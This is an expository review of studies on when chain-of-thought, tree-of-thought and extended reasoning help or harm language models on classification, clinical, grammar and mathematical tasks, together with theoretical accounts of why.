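*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested seven strategies on four small and five large models: direct answering, chain of thought, self-consistency, tree of thoughts, graph of thoughts, a long chain of thought, and "bagging of cues", which combines several independent fragments of reasoning. The long chain could use up to 2,048 tokens, while the other strategies were limited to 512 tokens per call.

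The models classified news articles by topic (four labels) and questions by the kind of answer they call for (six labels). The other three datasets have two labels each, for whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is ironic and whether a tweet is sarcastic. The main tests used no exemplars, and Guo and colleagues say they ran every combination five times. The table gives each large model's macro-F1, averaged over the five datasets.

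| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Long chain | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.5 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.4 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 77.1 |

Guo and colleagues put the typical gain from chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency on large models at 1% to 3%. This is slightly high, since across the five models chain-of-thought prompting added an average of 0.5 points and self-consistency added 1.0. Without DeepSeek-V3.2, the average effect of chain-of-thought prompting was slightly negative.

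Many of these differences could also be due to chance. Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary, but they don't make the test set larger. On the 500 questions in the question-type set, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Some results may not come from five runs. The tree-of-thought results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini show no variation on any dataset, which is very unlikely over five runs with randomly sampled answers.

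Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, so it was probably already reasoning before it gave each label, even when prompted to answer directly. That would leave little for a chain-of-thought prompt to add. The paper's efficiency scores imply that Gemini used about 190,000 tokens to label the news articles under the direct prompt, while Kimi K2 used under 7,000.

### Why one tree collapsed and another soared

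The tree-of-thought results vary far more than the others. This table shows the large models' macro-F1 with direct answering and then with a tree.

| Model | News topic | Question type | Film review | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 → 65.4 | 83.6 → 68.4 | 94.0 → 83.7 | 71.5 → 74.2 | 53.7 → 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 → 84.8 | 85.8 → 74.8 | 94.4 → 92.8 | 79.3 → 75.9 | 67.0 → 64.5 |
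| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 → 87.2 | 92.6 → 92.7 | 95.3 → 95.9 | 85.9 → 87.7 | 75.0 → 76.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.8 → 79.8 | 88.2 → 74.5 | 94.7 → 88.0 | 71.6 → 73.3 | 56.4 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 → 77.1 | 88.4 → 79.1 | 94.8 → 90.6 | 79.0 → 73.3 | 61.9 → 65.4 |

The largest drop and the largest gain both came from small models. With tree-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 82.8 to 48.0 on news topic classification, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 44.0 to 78.7 on irony detection.

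GPT-4o-mini's direct answers on news were sound, so a faulty baseline can't explain its fall. Branching alone can't explain it either, because the same model scored 82.1 with a graph of thoughts, and GPT-5.2 lost less than a point with a tree. Sometimes the extra reasoning led away from the right topic. For an article about the Indian state of Kerala setting up wireless internet kiosks, the direct answer was correctly "Sci/Tech", but the answer with a tree was "World".

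Errors in reading the models' answers may explain some of the rest of the drop. On film reviews, five very different models, from Gemma 3 4B to DeepSeek-V3.2, all scored about 82% to 84% with tree-of-thought prompting, down from 91% to 94% with direct answers. Such similar scores suggest a shared fault in the setup.

The scores also show that some responses had no valid label. A model that gives every text one of two labels can't have a macro-F1 higher than its accuracy, but Gemma's tree had a macro-F1 of 82.5 and an accuracy of 81.9% on film reviews. Four other models' trees show the same pattern, as do some direct answers, though the scores aren't enough to tell how common such responses were. The 512-token limit may also have cut off some answers, although GPT-4o-mini scored 86.7 on news with an ordinary chain under the same limit. With so many possible causes, the drop to 48.0 is poor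 evidence that trees must fail on classification.

Qwen3-8B's rise on irony is easier to explain, because its direct answers were badly biased. They were right 49.1% of the time on irony and only 32.1% on sarcasm, far worse than a coin toss. Its irony scores fit a model that calls almost every tweet ironic. For example, if 311 of the 784 tweets are ironic, a model that flags all of them and 399 of the other 473 gets 49.1% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 44.0.

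Almost anything that corrected this bias would have helped. An ordinary chain raised the score to 66.1, and self-consistency raised it to 75.1, only 3.6 points below the tree. With four exemplars in the prompt, an ordinary chain reached 78.2, nearly matching the tree. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.2 on irony when it answered directly, but only 61.8 with a tree.

### What the extra tokens buy

On average, GPT-5.2 used about 13 times as many tokens with self-consistency as with direct answering, and gained 0.4 points. Tree-of-thought used 17 times as many and gained 0.7 points. Long chain-of-thought gained more, about 1.7 points, with less than four times the tokens. Guo and colleagues report that many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens, but the multiple depends heavily on how short the direct answers are. Kimi K2 wrote little more than the label when answering directly, so tree-of-thought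 used nearly 200 times as many tokens.

The paper also divides macro-F1 by the number of tokens. Direct answering scores highest on this measure for 43 of the 45 model-dataset combinations, but the measure almost guarantees that result. If direct answering has a macro-F1 of 80, even a strategy that scores 100 can't beat it using more than 1.25 times as many tokens. It would be more useful to ask how much each corrected label is worth to the user.

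When labeled examples are available, a language model may not be needed. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) had language models choose articles for 15 medical literature reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the best setups averaged just over 0.4 without examples in the prompt and nearly 0.5 with them. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that counts words, scored 0.5 with a tiny fraction of the computation.

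### Clinical records

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, report losses across a much wider set of models. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations. Some tasks were classification, such as choosing a diagnosis. Others involved extracting names and events, answering questions or writing summaries, so the overall result doesn't measure classification alone.

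Chain-of-thought prompting failed to improve 82 of the 95 models and made nearly all of those worse. GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 44.8 to 43.3. The 13 models that improved gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points. Four other pairs of prompts, tested on four models, also produced losses every time, so the wording of one prompt does not explain the result.

Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are harmed less, but their data support this only for relative losses. The strongest fifth of models lost 5.8% of their direct-answering score, and the weakest fifth lost 9.9%. Because the weak models had much lower scores to begin with, they lost fewer points on average, about 1.7 compared with about 2.4 for the strongest fifth.

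GPT-4o's losses were larger on items where it wrote longer chains, rising from roughly 5% of its score with the shortest chains to 15% with the longest. Wu and colleagues compared both prompts on the same items, which partly controls for difficulty. Still, a confusing record may both lengthen the chain and make errors more likely, so the result doesn't show that shorter chains would have helped. The loss was smaller when the chain included more of the medical concepts in the record.

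They used OpenAI's o3 to check chains from four models for invented or medically false claims, omitted facts and incomplete reasoning. The chains came from three tasks, one predicting death and two diagnosing disease.

| Error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claim | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
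| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinician who reviewed a sample agreed with at least 97% of o3's error flags. In some cases, a model had treated a patient's past condition as current. Numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests were also more common in chains that led to wrong answers.

These errors don't fully explain the losses. GPT-4o made far fewer false claims than Llama 3.3 70B, yet with chain-of-thought prompting it lost 8.0% of its score across all 87 tasks, compared with 7.6% for Llama.

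The full results include several Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, so prompted chain-of-thought can also be compared with built-in reasoning.

| Model | Thinking off: direct prompt | Thinking off: chain prompt | Thinking on: direct prompt | Thinking on: chain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
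| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered every model's score, but turning on thinking with the direct prompt raised it by 1.7 to 6.1 points, so reasoning itself did not cause the drop. The chain prompt may have lowered scores because it asked for a detailed analysis in the visible response, which could interfere with the strict output formats. With the direct prompt, a thinking model could reason first and then return only the answer.

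### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their reasoning into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used six such tasks to predict where a chain of thought would harm a model's performance. They expected harm only where the cause of the human failure would also apply to a language model.

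One of these tasks uses an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules that generates strings of letters. People can often learn to recognize valid strings without being able to state the rules. The models saw 15 valid strings and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the 4,400 test strings were valid, and the rest had one letter changed.

| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
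|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Tree-of-thought prompting did only slightly better than chain-of-thought. On a subset of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers, 62.5% with a chain and 64.6% with a tree. Liu and colleagues get their headline drop of 36.3 points by comparing GPT-4o's 94.0% with the 57.7% that the reasoning model o1-preview scored on a subset of 440 problems. The change within GPT-4o is better evidence because the headline figure compares two different models.

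In another task, the models learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes through the list, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique color identified it exactly. All earlier answers stayed in the prompt, so a model only had to look up the color. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to label every vehicle correctly when it answered directly and 12.5 with chain-of-thought prompting. With a chain of thought, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score from following the 80% feature and ignoring the exceptions.

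Chain-of-thought prompting also lowered accuracy for all six models on a face-recognition task, where the relevant differences are hard to put into words. On the three tasks where Liu and colleagues didn't expect harm, the effects were mixed and sometimes strongly positive. In a poster for the 2025 conference version, they compared their 50 results with 378 from earlier work by Sprague and colleagues. Harm was significantly more common in Liu and colleagues' results, so the psychological findings were a useful guide to where chain-of-thought prompting fails.

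### Patterns the model has to infer

The artificial grammar task resembles the pattern tasks in *The Curse of CoT*, although the outputs there are grids, number lists or translated sentences instead of labels. In that paper, direct answering beat chain-of-thought by 5.1 points, ReAct by 8.0 and tree-of-thought by 9.6 across 16 models and nine datasets. Its lead over chain-of-thought grew with the number of examples in the prompt.

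Zheng tested whether a chain does harm simply because its length separates the examples from the answer. When models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down before answering, accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. On two datasets, however, filler gave higher accuracy than a real chain. Moving the finished chain before the examples raised accuracy substantially, but not to the level of direct answering. Part of the harm therefore comes from distance, and some of the rest comes from the chains' content.

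The explanations in the chains of thought were often wrong. On MiniSCAN, a small dataset of made-up commands, the models identified the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases but gave the right answer in 16.7% with chain-of-thought prompting, so many correct answers must have followed an incorrect explanation.

In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin et al. (2025) trace similar failures to errors in dividing the task, solving its parts and summarizing the answer. Prompts that targeted these errors improved accuracy without retraining, so some of the harm comes from badly structured reasoning chains.

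Built-in reasoning did not clearly help on these tasks. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, averaged 26.5% when answering directly and used about one-thirteenth as many tokens. Two smaller reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, did considerably worse than either.

### Explicit rules and newer reasoning models

Chains can help a great deal when a label depends on rules the model can state and check. In one task from *Mind Your Step*, models had to decide whether two statements contradict each other, such as "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". On one set of statements, GPT-4o scored 53.2% with direct answers, which is close to chance, and 93.9% with a chain. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Chains also brought a large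 gain on the murder mysteries that Sprague and colleagues tested, where several explicit conditions determine the answer.

The benefit of extra reasoning is limited even when the model receives the rules. Petty et al. (2026) gave models the full rules of a grammar and asked whether strings followed them. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but on larger grammars all of them, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, fell to near-chance accuracy. The models' chains of thought increasingly relied on incorrect shortcuts.

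Reasoning can still make some 2026 models worse at assigning simple labels. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on whether 800 strings read the same forward and backward. With four exemplars, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% with thinking off and 88.6% with thinking on. All its responses could be parsed, so parsing errors don't explain the drop. Palindromes are defined by a simple explicit rule, so having such a rule doesn't guarantee that reasoning will help. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes. DeepSeek-R1-32B appeared to gain from thinking on several tasks, but its "off" setting didn't stop it from reasoning.

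These models have at most 32 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. In other recent tests, the effect also depended on the question. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant in a social situation but made them worse at some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was associated with more failures on these questions, and limiting thinking tokens improved the results. The models often started from the answer options and looked for a justification. Making them reason before matching their conclusion to an option reduced this problem.

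## Why the gains differ across these cases

With chain-of-thought prompting, some models gained more than 40 points on school arithmetic, while GPT-4o lost 23 points on recognizing letter strings generated by a hidden grammar. The tasks differ in how many answers are possible, how many steps must be done in order, whether partial results can be checked, and whether the knowledge behind the answer is easy to put into words. The table compares the main cases on these four properties.

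| Case | Possible answers | Steps in order | Check on a partial result | Easy to put into words? | Effect of written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | Any number | 2 to 8 | Partly, by redoing the arithmetic | Yes | Large gain |
| Game of 24 | Many equations | 3, after a search | Yes, by quick trials | Yes | None from a chain, large gain from a tree |
| Two-hop questions from memory | Many names or numbers | 2 | Only against memory | Yes | Large gain |
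| Questions over documents | Any phrase in the documents | 2 to 4 | Partly, against the documents | Yes | Small gain, unless the steps guide a search |
| Long procedures | Very many | Tens to thousands | Yes, by a program | Yes | Large gain that fades with length |
| Text classification | 2 to 6 | Few or none | Rarely | Partly | Small gains and losses |
| Hidden grammar | 2 | One per letter, once the rules are known | No | Hardly | Loss |

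The entries are approximate, and the studies used different models, prompts and scoring methods. The properties also tend to occur together. School word problems, for example, have many possible answers, several steps in order and rules that are easy to state, so their large gains can't show which property matters most.

### A fixed number of layers per token

The best-developed explanation concerns steps that must happen in order. A transformer with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of computation before it writes a token, however long the prompt is. Each round processes every position in the prompt at once, so the model can do a lot in parallel but only a fixed amount in sequence. Each token it writes allows another 32 rounds that build on that token.

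Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row and then lists 100 swaps. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its fixed stack of layers. A model that writes the new order after every swap needs only the previous order and the next swap at each step.

To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of gates in sequence, however long the input. The circuit can have many gates side by side, including some that output the majority value of their inputs. A much larger class, P, contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

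Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did early work on basic mathematical and decision-making problems in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. According to Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, that work showed a chain lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem it probably can't solve without one. Merrill and Sabharwal then studied more generally how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes. The table summarizes current results for an input of n tokens, assuming numerical precision that grows slowly with n.

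| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows come from Merrill and Sabharwal. They had proved a looser limit for the second row, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists the tighter one.

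The proof for the third row shows how the steps help. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and tracks a single current state, such as the order of the cups. After reading the input, the transformer writes the machine's starting state. At each later step, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the network combines it with the last written state to get the new state. This takes n + 1 tokens. In the proof for the fourth row, each token also records what the machine has just written in its memory, and attention finds the most recent record for the memory location the machine needs.

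In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for transformers with fixed numerical precision, which is closer to how real models run. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only the part of TC⁰ that needs no majority votes, but T steps let them solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Intuitively, the model can write down the output of one gate at each step.

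They also trained small transformers on four artificial tasks. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version. The other three tasks, including rearrangements like those of the cups, probably require steps in order. Without a chain of thought, the networks needed many layers for these tasks or failed altogether, but with one they succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

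This account is also consistent with the result of the 2022 test in which dots replaced the written reasoning steps. A dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. But dots let the network do more computation in parallel, which may be why some newer models benefit from them.

A looped transformer, like the small one that succeeded on two-hop questions, can run more rounds in sequence without a chain. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that a chain allows, and in the same number of rounds.

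### What the theorems leave open

As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, the positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The limits apply to every trained model of the kind described, but the contrast between the rows depends on unproved conjectures, including that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which most theorists believe.

The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while a GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps. A network with dozens of layers might be able to do eight steps in a single pass, so the theorems don't show that it has to write them down. They don't show this for two-hop questions either, where the obstacle seemed to be training rather than the number of layers.

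Without written steps, even the large models that Sinha and colleagues tested could keep a running total of only a few numbers. A transformer could in principle add a whole list in one pass, because the additions can be done in parallel. Writing out the steps helped because the models had learned to add step by step rather than in parallel.

The theorems put no practical limit on the length of a useful chain, but their proofs assume that attention always retrieves exactly the right earlier token. Attention in trained models is less reliable, so these models become less accurate on long procedures.

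Solving the Game of 24 requires trying out possible steps as well as writing the three equations in the solution. GPT-4's chains contained almost none of these trials, so they gave the model little of the extra computation it needed. The external tree supplied the missing trials.

The serial account cannot explain why a chain would make a model worse. In theory, the model could always ignore its written steps and give the answer it would have given without them. The hidden grammars are hard for this account to explain. If they are finite-state grammars, as in most psychology experiments of this kind, a transformer that writes one step per letter could recognize all of them. But that result assumes the rules are already in the network's weights, so it does not apply to inferring them from 15 examples, as GPT-4o had to do.

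Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate such results to the behavior of trained models.

### Dividing one large choice into small ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, propose a theory that can explain losses as well as gains. They treat every question as a classification problem in which the model picks one of N possible answers. A chain of thought replaces that single choice with a series of choices, each among fewer options.

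Their estimate of the error for a direct answer is

error ≈ c · N^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

where c is a constant, D is the number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension of the input. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, for example, but photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, and d counts those ways.

More classes increase the error for two reasons. The same training examples have to cover more classes, so the nearest example of the right class is farther away. The classes also lie closer together, so the model's output has to change more sharply from one to the next. Each effect contributes a factor of N^(1/d), for a total of N^(2/d).

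A chain with n steps and m₁ to mₙ options can reach m₁ · … · mₙ different answers. Its error is at most the sum of the errors at each step:

error ≤ c · D^(−1/d) · (m₁^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d))

A chain therefore helps when it replaces one choice among many answers with a few choices among far fewer options. If we take d = 4 and leave out the shared factor c · D^(−1/d), each choice among m options adds √m to the score, where lower is better. With 10,000 possible answers, a direct choice scores 100, while four ten-way choices score 4 × √10, or about 12.6. With only four possible answers, a direct choice scores 2, while two binary choices score 2 × √2, or about 2.8, so the chain is worse.

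The theory also predicts that error is lowest with e^(d/2) options per step and (2/d) · ln N steps. For d = 4 and N = 10,000 answers, that is about seven options at each of four or five steps. Adding more steps raises the error again, which would explain why long reasoning sometimes hurts accuracy.

In tests on artificial data, small transformers behaved largely as predicted. They had to work out whether a statement at the end of a branching tree was true, and they made the fewest errors when each step had the same number of options. Redundant steps reduced accuracy when there were few options per step and improved it when there were many.

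The evidence from language models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that ranged from showing only the important steps to checking every step twice. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model made the fewest errors at intermediate response lengths. But the longer responses came from instructions and exemplars that repeated the same checks, so they differed in content as well as length. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern on three groups of competition problems but no clear best length on the hardest group. The researchers chose the groups to give the clearest signal and acknowledge that these experiments don't prove a best length exists.

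### Problems with counting answers

The comparison between direct answers and chains rests on upper bounds on error. Nadgir and colleagues derive a bound for direct answers under a favorable assumption about how sharply the model's output changes. They then treat that bound as the actual error and subtract the chain's upper bound from it. If the actual error of direct answering is below its bound, the predicted gain may not exist. A chain whose bound is higher than the direct answer's may also still make fewer errors.

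The predictions also depend heavily on d. By the formulas above, dividing a task into two equal steps lowers the estimated error only if the number of possible answers, N, is greater than 2^d. No other division has a lower threshold.

| Intrinsic dimension d | Best number of options per step | Answers needed before a division helps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 6.45 | 25 | 87 |
| 15 | 1,808 | 32,768 |
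| 30 | 3.3 million | 1.1 billion |

The value 6.45 comes from an experiment in which an image model sorted photographs into different numbers of groups. Nadgir and colleagues call it close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5 for the same images, though it lies outside that range. Using 15 instead of 6.45 raises the threshold from 87 answers to more than 30,000.

For language, they estimate d from the model's scores for possible next tokens. They plot the result for Qwen3-32B but don't give the number in the text, and the graphs that illustrate the theory use d = 2 and d = 3. If a word problem has about 10,000 plausible answers, d would have to be below about 13 for a chain to help at all. With d = 30, the best chain would have more than three million options at each step, far more than the number of tokens in a model's vocabulary. In real chains on GSM8K, the context usually leaves only a few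 plausible next tokens.

The theory also assumes that inputs with the same answer lie close together. When the researchers grouped the photographs at random instead of by meaning, the error hardly changed with the number of groups. Grouping word problems by answer may be closer to random grouping, because problems about trains, coins and birthdays can share the cafeteria problem's answer of 9 and have nothing else in common with it. If so, the theory may not apply to direct answers on GSM8K, where chains help most.

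The number of answers doesn't predict the effect of a chain very well either. MMLU's elementary mathematics questions have only four options, yet a chain helped Llama 3.1 8B greatly on them. Plausibly, the model first calculates a number and only then matches it to an option, so the real choice is among many numbers. But then we can't determine N from the question, which makes the theory much harder to test.

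The theory does not cover self-consistency or tree-of-thought search, which Nadgir and colleagues leave for future work. It also assumes the model can already identify which next steps are plausible. Many failures in the Game of 24 began with a first step that looked plausible but did not lead to a solution.

### Rules that are hard to state

In *Mind Your Step*, chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4o decide whether two statements contradict each other but made it worse at the hidden-grammar task. Both are yes-or-no tasks, so the number of answers can't account for the difference. A model can state the rules of logic and apply them one at a time. It has no such rules for the grammar, and if it writes down a wrong one, later steps will rely on it.

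This explanation also covers the pattern tasks in *The Curse of CoT*, where the written rules were usually wrong, and the tasks with faces whose differences are hard to describe. It is less precise than the mathematical accounts because nobody has a measure of how well knowledge can be put into words. It also doesn't explain why thinking hurt one model's performance on palindromes.

### Recovering from a mistake

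Most of these explanations treat a chain as a series of steps that are either right or wrong, but reasoning models also go back and correct themselves. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured how often this seems to work. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some trained to think at length. GPT-4o labeled each response for failures such as an invalid inference, a skipped step or a misreading. Their measure, the recovery rate, is the share of responses with at least one such failure that still reach the right answer.

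| Benchmark | Accuracy: thinking | Accuracy: ordinary | Recovery: thinking | Recovery: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 81.4% | 74.3% | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 51.4% | 51.5% | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reading) | 54.1% | 58.4% | 11.1% | 24.5% |
| VisualPuzzles | 36.5% | 29.7% | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 77.5% | 66.6% | 45.9% | 47.5% |
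| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 59.2% | 52.4% | 32.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH-500 and VisualPuzzles, the thinking models recovered more than twice as often and were more accurate. They also recovered more often on MMLU-Pro, but they made more logical mistakes, and the two effects canceled out. On MathVista and MMMU, they did better because they made fewer mistakes in the first place. Recovery therefore explains only part of the thinking models' advantage.

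The pattern reversed on LogiQA2, where the ordinary models took more shortcuts and were right more often. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that quickly recognizing an argument's form helps on this dataset. The evidence for this is thin. The paper counts a "lucky guess", meaning a right answer with wrong reasoning, as both a failure and a recovery. Its percentages imply that about 13% of the ordinary models' responses on LogiQA2 were right despite a failure, and GPT-4o labeled 11.8% of all their responses lucky guesses. Their recovery rate of 24.5% is also close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

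On MATH-500, lucky guesses seem to make up about two thirds of the thinking models' recoveries. Some of these are probably mislabeled corrections, because a faulty method seldom produces the right answer in mathematics. Among all responses with a failure, those in which the model corrected itself were also 39 percentage points more likely to be right. But GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labeled the responses, which may have biased it toward finding faults in the wrong ones.

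The ordinary models could usually write steps too, so the study mostly compares long chains with short ones. The benefit may also shrink as models get larger. On MathVista, the advantage of thinking fell from 18.3 points in models with 2 billion weights to 1.7 points in models with 32 billion.

Correcting mistakes is different from expressing doubt. Prompting Qwen3-4B to express uncertainty at every step lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. A prompt that asked it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, use the right subject knowledge and notice missing information raised the scores to 90.6% and 62.0%, respectively.

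### Questions with nothing to check against

A model can correct a mistake only if it can detect it. Quick trials can reveal mistakes in the Game of 24, but forecasts and moral dilemmas offer no similar test. Bogdan (2026) argues in *Free Energy Heuristics* that longer reasoning does harm when a reasoner can't tell which of its inferences are reliable. Each further consideration adds noise and false confidence, so stopping after one or two strong considerations is better.

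Bogdan fixed the prediction and the analysis before collecting data, then tested seven models on 45 questions at five reasoning lengths. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 points (plausible range 7.7 to 25.5) on forecasts, dilemmas and other questions without settled answers, but it did not do so on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the stronger open-weight models, less certain in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

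This supports the idea that checks matter, and is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated benchmarks because Bogdan assigned the lengths at random. However, when a question has no settled answer, someone has to decide what a good response looks like in order to score it. A long response that weighs both sides may lose points for not picking one, even if its reasoning is sound.

### Document questions and irony

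Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from chain-of-thought prompting on MuSiQue, a set of document questions. Both the serial account and the class-number theory predict a clear gain on such questions, because they have many possible answers and take two to four steps in order. The gain is probably missing because a network with dozens of layers can often make two or three short look-ups in one pass when the facts are in the prompt.

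The larger gains came when written steps guided a search. The theorems do not deal with missing information, and they do not explain why a model overlooks a document it was given or contradicts its own correct steps, or why tree-of-thought prompting fails when it treats the parts of a question as alternatives.

The hardest result to explain with these accounts is the large gain Guo and colleagues found when Qwen3-8B used a tree to detect irony. The task has no obvious sequence of steps and no way to check a partial result, and its two labels are too few to divide into smaller choices. The bias in the model's direct answers explains the gain better than any property of the task.
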